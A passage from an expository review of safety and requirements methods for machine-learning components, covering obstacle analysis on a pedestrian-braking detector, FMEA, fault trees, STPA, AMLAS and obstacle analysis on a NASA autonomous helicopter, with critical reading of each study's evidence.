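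Bennaceur and colleagues blame the slower processing, but that probably isn't the full explanation. At 25 mph, a car travels less than 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The delay would matter only if it built up over many images or if the car had almost no distance to spare. When the team changed the model's architecture and decision thresholds, the car missed fewer children but braked unnecessarily more often, which conflicts with the soft goal of smooth braking.

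They went back to the smaller detector and trained it further on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians. In scenarios that had previously failed, the collision rate fell from 100% to 0% in ordinary weather. In 50% fog, the share of runs in which the car braked successfully rose from 0% to 100%.

These are the best results in the study, but it doesn't report how many runs they are based on. If there were again five foggy runs, no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The starting failure rate was 100% because the team chose scenarios that had failed. A broader test would include new scenarios and scenarios that had previously succeeded, to check whether the extra training had made anything worse.

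The detector may also have improved partly by adapting to the simulator's graphics, which would not help on a real road. It had originally learned from photographs, and at baseline it was unreliable even for simulated adults. The new examples came from CARLA-BSP, a dataset that other researchers made with the same simulator. Training a second copy on 1,000 simulated adults would have shown how much of the gain depended on the examples being children.

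A much smaller update barely helped. The team labelled 50 failures and trained the detector on 45 of them for 8 to 16 more rounds. Its confidence rose by less than 5%, and it still failed with children and in fog. Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that a few corrections cannot fill a structural gap in the data. The experiment shows that 45 examples were too few here, but leaves open whether 200 would have been enough.

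The third kind of countermeasure, at the system level, changed the braking controller and left the detector as it was. The detector had often detected the children, but with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. The new controller starts braking gently at 30% confidence and brakes fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% of runs to 8% (2 of 25), and the car stopped every time for adults in bright or dark clothing.

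With so few runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The controller also does nothing if the detector's confidence stays below 30%, which may be how the two remaining collisions happened. The lower threshold should make the car brake more often for shadows and signposts, but the study does not report how often it did.

The 0% is for the retrained detector and the 8% is for the cautious controller. Bennaceur and colleagues combine these results in their summary, which says that "cross-layer mitigation" cuts child collisions to 8% and eliminates the failures in ordinary weather, but they report no test of the two countermeasures together. The figures also do not show that retraining is the better choice. If the countermeasures were equally effective, each had 25 runs, and there were two collisions in total, both collisions would occur with the cautious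 controller about a quarter of the time by chance.

Finally, the team wrote requirements that set limits on visibility, thresholds for processing time and confidence, and graded guarantees about braking when the detector's confidence is low. These changed what the car is guaranteed to do, but there is no measurement of their effect.

Engineers then repeat the whole cycle, because a countermeasure at one level can cause a new failure at another. REAL does not guarantee that this process will end with all requirements met.

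Extra training and cautious braking are standard techniques, and an engineer could have tried both without obstacle analysis after seeing the car hit simulated children. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not isolate the effect of REAL from that of the techniques, and that the study was not designed to show an advantage over an ordinary requirements process. To test for such an advantage, researchers would have to give two teams the same system and testing budget, let only one team use the framework, and compare the resulting cars. The study also covers only one learned component in a simple task, and no stakeholders took part, so it offers no evidence on how people would decide which failures they can accept.

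Better evidence may be slow to arrive. In a 2026 talk, *Are We Advancing?*, Dąbrowski said that research on requirements for machine learning grew strongly until about 2022 and has declined since, as researchers turned to language models that help write requirements and to systems of software agents.

### Goals that depend on data

The braking team could get 1,000 more examples of children from an existing dataset. In many projects, missing examples are harder to get, and engineers find out only late that a goal depends on data they do not have. Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which this problem affected almost every decision in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*. Since late 2020, they have worked with a British law enforcement agency on a system that helps investigators prioritise suspects in online child sexual abuse cases.

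The team interviewed 11 investigators and extracted 557 different goals, which they narrowed to 30 that the prototype should meet. A goal modeller would normally assign each of these to an agent that can observe and control what the goal refers to. It is hard to say whether a trained model can observe something. Its input is only text, such as chat logs and forum posts. The sign that investigators care about must appear in that text, and the team must have enough labelled examples for the model to learn to recognise it.

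Much of the project therefore consisted of comparing goals with labels. For example, the investigators spoke of "high harm", which people understood differently and which matched no label in the data. The psychologists and linguists on the team had developed 636 labels for behaviour and 173 for language, and had marked almost 200,000 passages with them. But only 106 of the behavioural labels and 59 of the linguistic ones corresponded to anything in the goal model. Where a goal had no matching label, the team added one, asked the agency for more data or changed the goal. If none of this worked, they gave the goal to a person or dropped it. In the end, the team assigned 15 of the 30 goals to trained models, 13 to conventional software and 2 to investigators.

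In conventional goal modelling, an operation has a condition that must be true once it finishes. For a trained model, the team also replaced this condition with a description of the input, a statement that the model outputs the probability of a certain feature, and minimum test scores, such as a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.85. They cared more about recall because missing a relevant suspect is worse than checking an irrelevant one.

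| Labelled examples | Language model: precision, recall | Rule learner: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 957 | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| 664 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.68, 0.70 |
| 72 | 0.62, 1.00 | 0.83, 1.00 |

The language model was BERT, a relatively small model that the team fine-tuned for each feature. The rule learner infers probabilistic logical rules and was meant for goals with few examples. It did better than BERT on the smallest set, which suggests that a shortage of data can sometimes be a reason to change the kind of model. However, the comparison covers only three features, and perfect recall on the smallest set is weak evidence. If the team had held back a fifth of the 72 examples for testing, 14 successes out of 14 would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 19%.

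A shortage of labelled examples works like an obstacle that engineers can find before they train anything. Alrajeh and colleagues, who did not carry out an obstacle analysis, propose recording which datasets and labels each lowest-level goal relies on. In the braking project, engineers might have seen from such a record at the start that the training photographs contained too few children at the distances that matter.

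### Recognising an obstacle in use

A search before release finds conditions in which the detector fails, but the car will still meet them after release. In *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford (2022) adds a second neural network designed to recognise such conditions while the system is running. The example is a small rover that uses a trained detector to avoid people and vehicles on a construction site.

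Its goal model contains two obstacles: the detector is degraded, or the detector is compromised. Neither names a cause such as dust or rain, because the engineers can plan a response without knowing it. The obstacles have numerical definitions, based on how far a condition lowers the detector's recall:

| Drop in recall | State of the detector | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 points | Little affected | Carry on |
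| From 5 to below 10 points | Degraded | Slow down and keep further away from objects |
| 10 points or more | Compromised | Stop |

The rover cannot count the people it misses while it drives, so Langford prepares a predictor in advance. A search program adds simulated dust, rain or lens flare of many strengths and forms to ordinary images, and measures how much each change degrades the detector's performance. The predictor, which is the second network, then learns to predict the detector's state from the camera image alone. In one scenario, a lorry raises a cloud of dust, the predictor reports a degraded detector, and the rover slows down until the dust settles.

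The predictor is also a learned component and makes mistakes. Langford tested predictors of this kind on images from two public driving datasets, using three slightly different categories: the detector misses objects in general, it misses pedestrians, or it works normally. With the largest training sets, average accuracy ranged from 60% for rainfall to 88% for fog, compared with 33% for random guessing. In rain, the predictor tended to overestimate the risk. On one dataset it recognised only 27% of harmless rainfall as harmless, so a vehicle that relied on it would slow down unnecessarily in most harmless showers. The errors with lens flare were more worrying, because on the other dataset the predictor correctly categorised only 40% of the flares that hid pedestrians.

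Langford, Chan and colleagues introduced the goal-model method in *MoDALAS*, with the stated aim of making people more confident that a learned component is used only in conditions like those its developers validated. In *Anunnaki*, Langford, Zilberman and Cheng (2024) built the method into a larger framework of small, independent programs. One of these programs can replace the detector during operation with another that has had extra training for rain or fog, and Langford's dissertation describes an early version of it. Langford and colleagues demonstrated the framework on a rover and a drone.

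Anunnaki changes the system's behaviour but not its requirements, and Bennaceur and colleagues name this as the main difference from REAL. The predictor also recognises only the types of interference simulated beforehand, so it would have no basis for reporting a degraded detector when faced with reflective strips.

### Redrawing the operational design domain

When training and cautious control are not enough, engineers can change the domain assumptions instead. In REAL, they replace D with a narrower description D″ for which

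D″, S ⊨ R

holds again. For example, they may declare that the car's operational design domain does not include fog. The detector is the same as before, and so is the requirement, but collisions in fog no longer count as violations.

This is reasonable because every system has conditions in which it does not work, and a manufacturer who states them is more honest than one who leaves them out. Buyers can then decide whether the car suits their region, and testers know what to cover. Bennaceur and colleagues similarly argue that a revised domain clarifies the limits within which anyone can defend a safety claim.

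But narrowing the domain can make the satisfaction argument valid for any detector. An engineer could exclude fog, then children, then bright clothing, until the domain contained only scenarios that the car had already passed, and the argument would be valid at every stage. Weakening a goal carries the same danger, but here the exception is in the assumptions, where someone who reads only the requirements will not see it.

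Narrowing the domain makes people safer only if something keeps the system inside it. Take again the invented detector that misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 30% in fog. It misses 68 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters if a fifth of them happen in fog. If the manufacturer only excludes fog in the manual, the miss rate inside the domain falls from 6.8% to 1%, but the car still misses 68 people. Now suppose that the car recognises fog in 90% of the foggy encounters and refuses to drive itself in them. It then misses 14 pedestrians instead of 68, 8 in clear weather and 6 in the fog it fails to recognise. Someone may still drive by hand through the fog in the other 180 encounters, which has its own risks.

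So excluding a condition creates a new goal, which is to keep the system from operating in that condition, and this goal has its own obstacles. The car may not recognise the fog, or may recognise it only once it is on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous. Langford's rover can halt when lens flare blinds it. That fail-safe is convincing on a construction site but would be less convincing at 70 mph.

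For other conditions, no such goal is possible. A car can stay out of fog, but it cannot stay away from children, who may step into the road wherever it drives. If engineers limited the domain to pedestrians taller than 1.2 metres, they could not enforce the limit, and the safety goal would no longer cover some of the people it most needs to protect. Bennaceur and colleagues rightly treated children as part of the domain and tried to make the detector recognise them. Their later change to the requirements, which ties the braking guarantee to the pedestrian's size and visibility, is less clearly right. If this weakens the guarantee for small pedestrians, the people who asked for a car that does not hit anyone should decide whether to accept it.

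## Other hazard analyses used on learned components

Obstacle analysis starts from goals, so engineers can miss a danger that violates no goal they have written down, such as a car that brakes when the road is empty. Safety engineers also use methods that start from a component, an accident or a command. To see how these differ, suppose a child steps into the road on a clear day and the braking system's detection component reports nothing.

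### Failure modes and effects analysis

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each component in turn, list the ways it could fail and work out what each failure would cause. They score each failure for its severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three scores, called the risk priority number, helps them decide which failures to deal with first. Two rows for the detection component might look like this, with invented scores from 1 to 5:

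| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Risk number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing when a pedestrian is there | The car does not brake and may hit the pedestrian | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Reports a pedestrian on an empty road | The car brakes sharply and the car behind may hit it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |

Because engineers consider every way the output could be wrong, they find the false report even if it isn't mentioned in any goal. But the first row has a single frequency score for all missed pedestrians. If the detector misses most children and hardly any adults, the score doesn't show the difference, and FMEA gives engineers no technique for discovering it. Engineers using FMEA also consider one failure at a time, so they can overlook harmful combinations.

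FMEA risk scores depend on how far the analyst follows the consequences. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) examines a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. Its FMEA gave radar and camera errors a risk number of 18 out of a possible 125, among the three lowest of 21 failures. The recorded effect was that the driver gets no warning, but the automatic brakes rely on the same radar and camera, and a colleague who analysed the system with another method rated a missing detection signal as catastrophic. The study also describes its detection score inconsistently, in one place as rising with the ease of detection and in another with the difficulty.

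### Fault tree analysis

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the American Minuteman missile. Engineers start from a bad event and work back to its possible causes, which they join with AND and OR as in an obstacle tree. For the child in the road, a small tree might be:

- **The car hits the child**
  - The brakes fail
  - OR nobody applies the brakes in time
    - The driver does not brake AND
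    - The braking system sends no command
      - The detector does not report the child
      - OR the controller does not act on the report

Engineers then look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the accident. Here there are three: the brakes fail; the detector misses the child and the driver does not brake; or the controller ignores the report and the driver does not brake. The first contains a single event, so the car has no backup if the brakes fail. Low sun that dazzles both the camera and the driver would be another single cause, but the analysis includes it only if someone thinks to add it.

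Unlike the FMEA table, the fault tree shows that a missed child leads to an accident only if the driver also fails to brake. However, the tree stops at "the detector does not report the child". Engineers can give this event a probability. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Dong and colleagues that does so for learned components by combining fault trees with HAZOP, in which a team looks for ways each part of a system could deviate from its design. A fault tree covers only the event at its root, so engineers need a second tree for unnecessary braking.

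### STPA

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control. Control can be inadequate because a part is broken, but *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) points out that a system can also be unsafe when every component works as intended. The Warsaw crash is an example.

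*RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** Engineers name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. **Model the control structure.** They draw a diagram of the commands that people and machines give, and the feedback they receive.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, they look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard.
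4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why each unsafe action might occur.
5. **Derive safety requirements.** They write constraints that prevent the unsafe actions.

In the third step, engineers check each command for four kinds of problem. For the brake command, the results might be:

| Problem | Unsafe context |
|---|---|
| The controller does not send it | A child is in the car's path |
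| The controller sends it | The road is empty and another car is close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car no longer has enough distance to stop |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The detector loses the child for a few images and the controller releases the brakes |

Missing the child is one cause of the first problem. Engineers could easily overlook the danger in the last row if they considered only whether the detector finds the child. A detector that recognises the child in most images could still cause a collision if the controller responds to every gap in detection.

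Engineers treat the driver as a controller too, and consider what the driver believes about the car. A driver who has often seen the car brake for adults may wait for it to brake for the child. Some dangerous situations involve no failure. If the car hands control back to the driver in thick fog, as specified, and the driver takes over as fast as anyone could, there are still a few seconds when nobody is ready to brake.

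*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) distinguishes STPA from FMEA because STPA searches for unsafe states of the system and does not focus on reliability or likelihood. Engineers therefore can't use STPA to determine whether the detector misses one child in ten or one in a million.

### What STPA has found in learned components

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often self-driving vehicles. All 31 produced safety requirements, and four also produced test cases. Only two modelled how people develop the system as well as how it operates. This is a serious gap, because a diagram of a car in use does not show who chose the training images or what they left out. None of the papers analysed the internals of the trained model.

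Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds the development stages and the neural network's layers to the control diagram. They applied it to YOLOv3, an object detector, on an underwater vehicle. This is a direct use of STPA on learned perception, but the results are on a project website rather than in the paper. The paper reports findings for an emergency brake whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives.

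| Where the problem arises | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Preparing the training | The developer leaves a goal out of the reward function |
| Training | The developer chooses the wrong settings |
| Use | The controller does not give the correct braking signal |
| Inside the network | A layer extracts too little information from its input |
| Inside the network | The estimated value of an action differs from its true value |

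Of these, only the missing braking signal would have been easy to find with ordinary STPA. The incomplete reward function is the most useful addition because it links an on-road failure to a specific developer decision that someone else can review.

The requirements are less impressive. To correct the wrong value estimates, the team recommends varying the training data, balancing exploration of new actions against use of known ones, replaying past experiences during training and adding intermediate rewards. These are standard techniques, and the training described in the paper already includes a buffer for replaying experiences. REAL's simulations identified failures involving children and fog, but none of the paper's printed results identifies a situation in which the brake fails.

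The STPA results in Sulaman and colleagues' study of a collision-avoidance system have a similar weakness. The listed causes of a wrong or missing detection signal are faulty sensors and lost, corrupted or delayed messages. They don't include software that fails to recognise a child when the camera is working. An analyst could add this cause, but only if they already knew that trained detectors fail in this way.

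### AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York, serves a different purpose. Engineers use it to build a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It does not include a search for hazards in the whole system. Someone must already have done this with another method and written the safety requirements that result. AMLAS then has six stages:

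| Stage | What engineers have to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements apply to the learned component | Descriptions of the system, the component and the operating environment |
| 2. Requirements | That the requirements on the model capture those safety requirements | Performance and robustness requirements, with expert reviews or simulations |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Data requirements, three separate datasets and a log of how the team produced them |
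| 4. Learning | That the team chose and trained the model appropriately | A log of decisions and reasons, with internal test results |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data not used in development | Independent test results and, where feasible, mathematical proofs |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still meets them in the real system | Integration tests, a log of assumptions and arrangements for monitoring |

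Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs. In the first stage, engineers require it to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres. In the second, they turn this and two other requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, which the model must also achieve in set ranges of rain, fog and glare. In the third, they find that the images come from Germany but the car is meant for British roads, so they remove the irrelevant signs. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones.

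This makes each step open to challenge, but following the stages does not ensure good requirements. The 95% target, like the accuracy target for the lane-keeping model, does not limit how the errors are distributed, so a detector could meet it and still miss one particular sign in every image.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) apply AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. They believe this is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people outside York. A radar finds objects, and a trained model decides from camera images whether each one is a person. The model may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of five-image sequences, it may also miss each pedestrian within 80 metres at most once, which limits how often misses can occur together.

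The team identified two hazards: missed pedestrians and "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that is not a person. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. This rating is valid only if the driver is watching the road. They rated ghost braking as less severe but not controllable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

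SMIRK has a "safety cage" that rejects images unlike the training data, to guard against ghost braking. This is sensible for an unfamiliar object such as a traffic cone, but a person in unusual clothing may also look unlike the training data. If the cage rejects that image, it causes the other hazard, a failure to brake for a pedestrian.

The safety case required 34 kinds of document, dataset and other evidence, even for a deliberately simple operating domain. Borg and colleagues also warn that simulated data are especially weak at providing examples of things that are not pedestrians. Real roads contain far more of these than anyone is likely to simulate.

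### How the methods compare with obstacle analysis

| Method | Starting point | People | Unknown situations | New requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle analysis | A goal | Agents who may not meet expectations | Found only if the domain description or simulator can express them | Yes, new or changed goals |
| FMEA | A component | Often only those whom a failure affects | A failure can be listed without a known cause | Not necessarily; the main output is a ranked list of failures |
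| Fault tree analysis | A bad event | Human errors can be events in the tree | A cause nobody thinks of is missing from the tree | No, sets of causes |
| STPA | Losses and the commands that could lead to them | Controllers with their own commands and beliefs | An unsafe command can be listed without a known cause | Yes, safety constraints |
| AMLAS | Existing safety requirements | Mainly part of the system description | Difficult test cases and monitoring in use | Yes, for the model and data |

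Of these methods, obstacle analysis and STPA are the most similar. Engineers can use either to consider people and software together and to derive new requirements. STPA gives more specific prompts about timing and about what a person believes. In *Application and comparison of STPA and functional safety analysis in ACC system*, Xia, Xi and colleagues (2022) compared STPA with a combination of older methods on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. They likewise concluded that STPA covers people's decision errors and interactions between components as well as component failures.

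Obstacle analysis has the advantage that analysts can formally check whether a set of obstacles is complete, given the domain properties. Qi and colleagues cite the STPA handbook for the claim that STPA's four kinds of unsafe command are complete, but finding the causes still depends on experts.

None of the methods solves the problem of unknown situations. With FMEA or STPA, engineers can plan for a missed pedestrian without knowing why the detector would miss one, for example by making the car drive slowly near schools. But to make misses rarer, they need to know the conditions that cause them. Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) tell students in *Planning for Mistakes*, a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, that "we can only mitigate risks we know", and they call hazard analysis "structured brainstorming".

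The automotive standard ISO 21448 goes further by having developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. That estimate has the same limits as any other test result. Some hazards appear only after release. Paterson and colleagues report that a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, which had gone through AMLAS, sometimes correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the tissue. Its developers had not listed this hazard and had to revise their analysis.

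Engineers can also combine the methods. Kaestner and Vasilescu teach students to find losses and requirements with the first steps of STPA, then look for causes with a fault tree. For the braking system, engineers could use an STPA table to find the missing goal about unnecessary braking, obstacle analysis to identify what would violate it, and AMLAS to organise the evidence that the retrained detector meets the resulting requirements.

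### Hazards found and effort spent

The most careful comparison is Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). They divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning.

| Method | "Recall" | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
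|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.443 | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements. But the three recall figures add up to 1, so they appear to be each method's share of everything the students wrote down. Recall normally means the share of all necessary requirements that a method found, which nobody knew. The experiment also did not measure whether the extra requirements were important. Each session had a two-hour limit, so some of the STPA groups may have run out of time.

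Experienced analysts produced a more even result. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Together they found 30 different hazards, of which FMEA alone found eight and STPA alone found 11. (A diagram in the paper gives nine for STPA, because 13 of the FMEA hazards correspond to only 11 broader STPA hazards.) Neither method found a hazard caused by human error, although the system includes a driver.

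These counts depend on which hazards the researchers treated as the same. They list "erroneous radar and camera" as found only by FMEA and incorrect input from the object detection system as found only by STPA, though these look like the same problem. A different person carried out each analysis, so the differences may also come from the analysts. Still, each list contained hazards missing from the other, which is a reason to use more than one method on a critical system.

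Evidence on effort is even more mixed. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* cites a study of a four-wheel-drive system in which STPA was much faster than the alternatives, the opposite of the result with the students. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which recommends the method for the most capable AI models, describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests that STPA can produce useful results with modest effort, but the engineers did not compare it with another method.

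*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) compares the methods on automatic emergency braking, but it uses a model of how readily people accept a technology, which does not measure how many real hazards a method finds. Qi and colleagues did compare methods on a learned component. They rated DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, and DeepSTPA as more costly and difficult, but they gave no counts or hours. They acknowledge that the result is unsurprising, since a diagram with more control actions gives an analyst more to find.

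There is very little evidence for choosing between these methods for learned components, and none of these comparisons includes obstacle analysis. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains part of the difficulty. Researchers could find out how many causes a method misses by comparing its results with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime. They often compare it with another method instead, which cannot reveal a hazard that both have missed.

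## When software takes over a person's tasks: the NASA helicopter

Engineers at NASA combined obstacle analysis with failure tables and fault trees on a small helicopter whose software gradually took over tasks from people on the ground. In a system like this, a person can have four roles:

| Role | What the person does | Example on the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | Carries out the action | A pilot on the ground flies by remote control |
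| Approver | Decides whether the software may act | The ground crew goes through a checklist before handing control to the computer |
| Monitor | Watches for signs of trouble | The crew follows flight data and camera images on screens in a trailer |
| Rescuer | Takes over or limits the harm once something has gone wrong | The pilot regains control if the computer's commands stop |

The examples come from *The NASA/Army Autonomous Rotorcraft Project* (2003), in which Whalley, Freed and colleagues describe the project's early equipment and plans.

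One person can have several roles, and engineers can remove one role while keeping the rest. Scales of autonomy usually combine these roles into a single ranking. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels named after the user's part: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer is both a monitor, who can read activity logs, and a rescuer, who can only press an emergency off switch. Requirements engineers need to keep the roles separate because removing each one changes a different part of the goal model.

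### From an expectation to a requirement

When a person performs a task, the goal model contains an expectation, such as "the pilot enables reverse thrust once the plane is moving on the runway". Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, work out what changes if engineers give this goal to the autopilot instead:

MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled

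The autopilot cannot meet the goal as written, because it cannot observe whether the plane is moving on the runway. The engineers have to replace the goal with three statements:

| Statement | Kind | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning | Domain assumption | Nobody |
| The sensor sends pulses exactly when the wheels are turning | Expectation | Wheel sensor |
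| When the sensor sends pulses, reverse thrust is enabled at the next moment | Requirement | Autopilot |

Each statement has its own obstacles. Aquaplaning makes the first false, as it did at Warsaw, and a broken sensor makes the second false. Pilots also fail, for instance by reacting late, so automation replaces one set of obstacles with another.

Letier and van Lamsweerde describe an agent by the variables it can monitor and those it can control. They also divide the variables in a goal into C, the ones that the goal is meant to constrain, and M, all the others. An agent can take responsibility for the goal only if

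M ⊆ Mon ∪ Ctrl

C ⊆ Ctrl

Mon and Ctrl are the sets of variables that the agent monitors and controls. The first line means that the agent must monitor or control everything in M. If it doesn't, it lacks monitorability, which is the autopilot's problem here. The second line means that the agent must control everything in C, and an agent that doesn't lacks controllability.

The paper proves that an agent can be unable to realise a goal for only three other reasons. The goal may depend on the future, as when a level-crossing gate must be open whenever no train will arrive in the next few minutes. Outside conditions may make the goal impossible, for example if no ambulance is available near an incident. Or the goal may have no deadline, so the agent could postpone it forever.

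Removing an approver creates similar work. At first, the helicopter's ground crew decided when to switch to computer control, using a manual checklist and some automatic status checks. Whalley and colleagues planned to have a diagnostic program make this decision. Every item the crew checks by eye then needs a sensor or a test. The program would miss anything an experienced crew would notice that isn't on the checklist, because nobody has written it down as a goal.

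When software takes over monitoring from the crew, the expectation "the crew notices that the picture is black" becomes a requirement that the software detect black pictures. It needs access to the image and a rule for what counts as too dark.

A goal model usually represents a rescuer as part of a goal restoration, which takes effect after an obstacle has occurred. On the helicopter, a timer returned control to the remote pilot if commands from the research computer stopped. If the pilot's commands were also missing, a second timer idled the engine and set the rotor blades for minimum lift, which brings the helicopter down wherever it is. Without a pilot, only this crude response would remain. Engineers who want something better have to add a goal, such as flying to a safe place and landing there, that the software can meet without help from the ground.

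### A helicopter with more and more autonomy

The US Army and NASA started the Autonomous Rotorcraft Project in 2000. It used two Yamaha RMAX helicopters, a remote-controlled model for seeding and spraying crops that can carry about 65 pounds. NASA hoped to apply the results to planetary exploration. At the time, experts on Earth were planning the path of a Mars rover that moved a few metres a day.

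Lutz, Patterson-Hine and colleagues (2007) describe their part in the project in *Using obstacle analysis to identify contingency requirements on an unpiloted aerial vehicle*. They joined when the helicopter was beginning regular autonomous flights in a restricted airspace, so its requirements changed while it was already flying. Collision avoidance, for example, went through several stages:

1. A pilot on the ground steered the helicopter around simulated buildings.
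2. Software calculated a path around the buildings before each flight, and the helicopter followed it.
3. The software also took account of objects that appeared during the flight, such as another hovering helicopter.
4. In a planned version, the software would find its path during the flight from its own camera images.

Avoiding a building depended on the pilot's skill in the first stage and on the accuracy of the map in the second. *Design, Integration, and Flight Test Results for an Autonomous Surveillance Helicopter* (Whalley, Freed and colleagues, 2005) describes flight tests from the same project at a rescue training site with a mock collapsed building and two towers. The helicopter stayed within 10 cm of its planned path, even in strong turbulence. The team had marked the obstacles on the map beforehand, so the tests show that the helicopter could follow a path precisely, not that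 the path would have avoided a tower missing from the map.

The project asked Lutz and colleagues to examine two subsystems, communications and cameras. Many unpiloted aircraft of the time ended the flight, sometimes with a hard landing, if they lost their radio link. With better software, the helicopter could instead fly to a chosen meeting point and land normally. The cameras were essential to some missions and provided backup information about position and distance when other components failed.

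### Five steps, applied informally

The team used a simplified version of van Lamsweerde and Letier's method, with five steps: identify the goals, identify the responsible agents, identify the obstacles, list ways to resolve each obstacle, and choose one. They worked by hand and drew a goal model only for the parts of the system that confused the developers or caused disagreement. For the rest, they used existing diagrams and explanations from the project's experts. These simplifications made the method practical for a team that had never modelled its goals, but made it impossible to prove that the list of obstacles was complete.

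To find obstacles, they first made failure tables. For each input to the software, they considered what would happen if it was missing, wrong or badly timed, and they also considered the software freezing or entering the wrong state. The tables stayed small, with 21 failure modes for one goal and 29 for another, because each covered only failures relevant to that goal. Three rows concerned a request to process an image on board:

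| Failure of the request | Possible effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| It does not arrive | The image stays uncompressed and may overfill the memory | Compress images by default |
| It contains unsuitable settings | The image is too poor for surveillance or an autonomous landing | Restrict the settings to ones that suit the mission |
| It applies to an earlier or later image | A usable image arrives late | Put a time on each image |

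Only the unsuitable settings had potentially major consequences. Another row covered images with the wrong position or orientation data, which could cause the software to make a wrong control decision.

The team then built fault trees to find causes other than the failure of a single component. The helicopter judged distances by comparing a left and a right image. It had two cameras on the left, one greyscale and one colour, so it lost the left image only if both failed. It had only one camera on the right, so a single failure there was enough to stop stereo imaging.

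Listing the possible resolutions and choosing between them took the most work. Van Lamsweerde had estimated that a typical project spends 9% of its effort on checking models with stakeholders, negotiating alternatives and revising. Lutz and colleagues ranked this work first by effort among their own tasks, although they had not logged their hours.

### Obstacles and the gaps they exposed

The trees led to the obstacle of someone leaving the cap on a camera lens, which can happen even when no part is broken. This had already happened on other unpiloted aircraft. It became a serious obstacle when software took over landing, because the software relies on the cameras and has only a black image if the cap is on. A pilot who can see the helicopter from the ground can land it without the cameras.

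Detecting such a fault is often easier than identifying it. The team used a commercial diagnostic tool to model which failures the software could tell apart. At one point, the model showed that the software could not distinguish a dirty lens from a fault in the distance calculation. Both led to poor stereo imaging, and the software had no data to tell them apart.

The tool also produced a sequence of checks. If only the right image was bad, the software would attribute the fault to the right camera. If both images were bad, it would attribute the fault to the stereo processing. The second conclusion assumes that the cameras do not fail together, as they would if someone left more than one lens cap on. An engineer reading the checks one at a time could miss this common cause.

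Another obstacle was that the images could exceed the available memory. The obvious countermeasures are to store smaller images or fewer of them. To store fewer, the software might keep only the images most likely to show the target, judging by the helicopter's position and orientation and the camera's direction. These variables belong to M in Letier and van Lamsweerde's terms, but the camera software had no access to the satellite positioning data, so it lacked monitorability.

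The same countermeasure also exposed a lack of controllability. The software that limited how many images went into memory had to raise or lower the minimum priority for storing an image, but it did not control that threshold. Similarly, software can adjust image compression for a twilight landing only if it controls the compression settings. A requirement such as "store fewer images" is incomplete unless it specifies what the software has to read and what it has to change.

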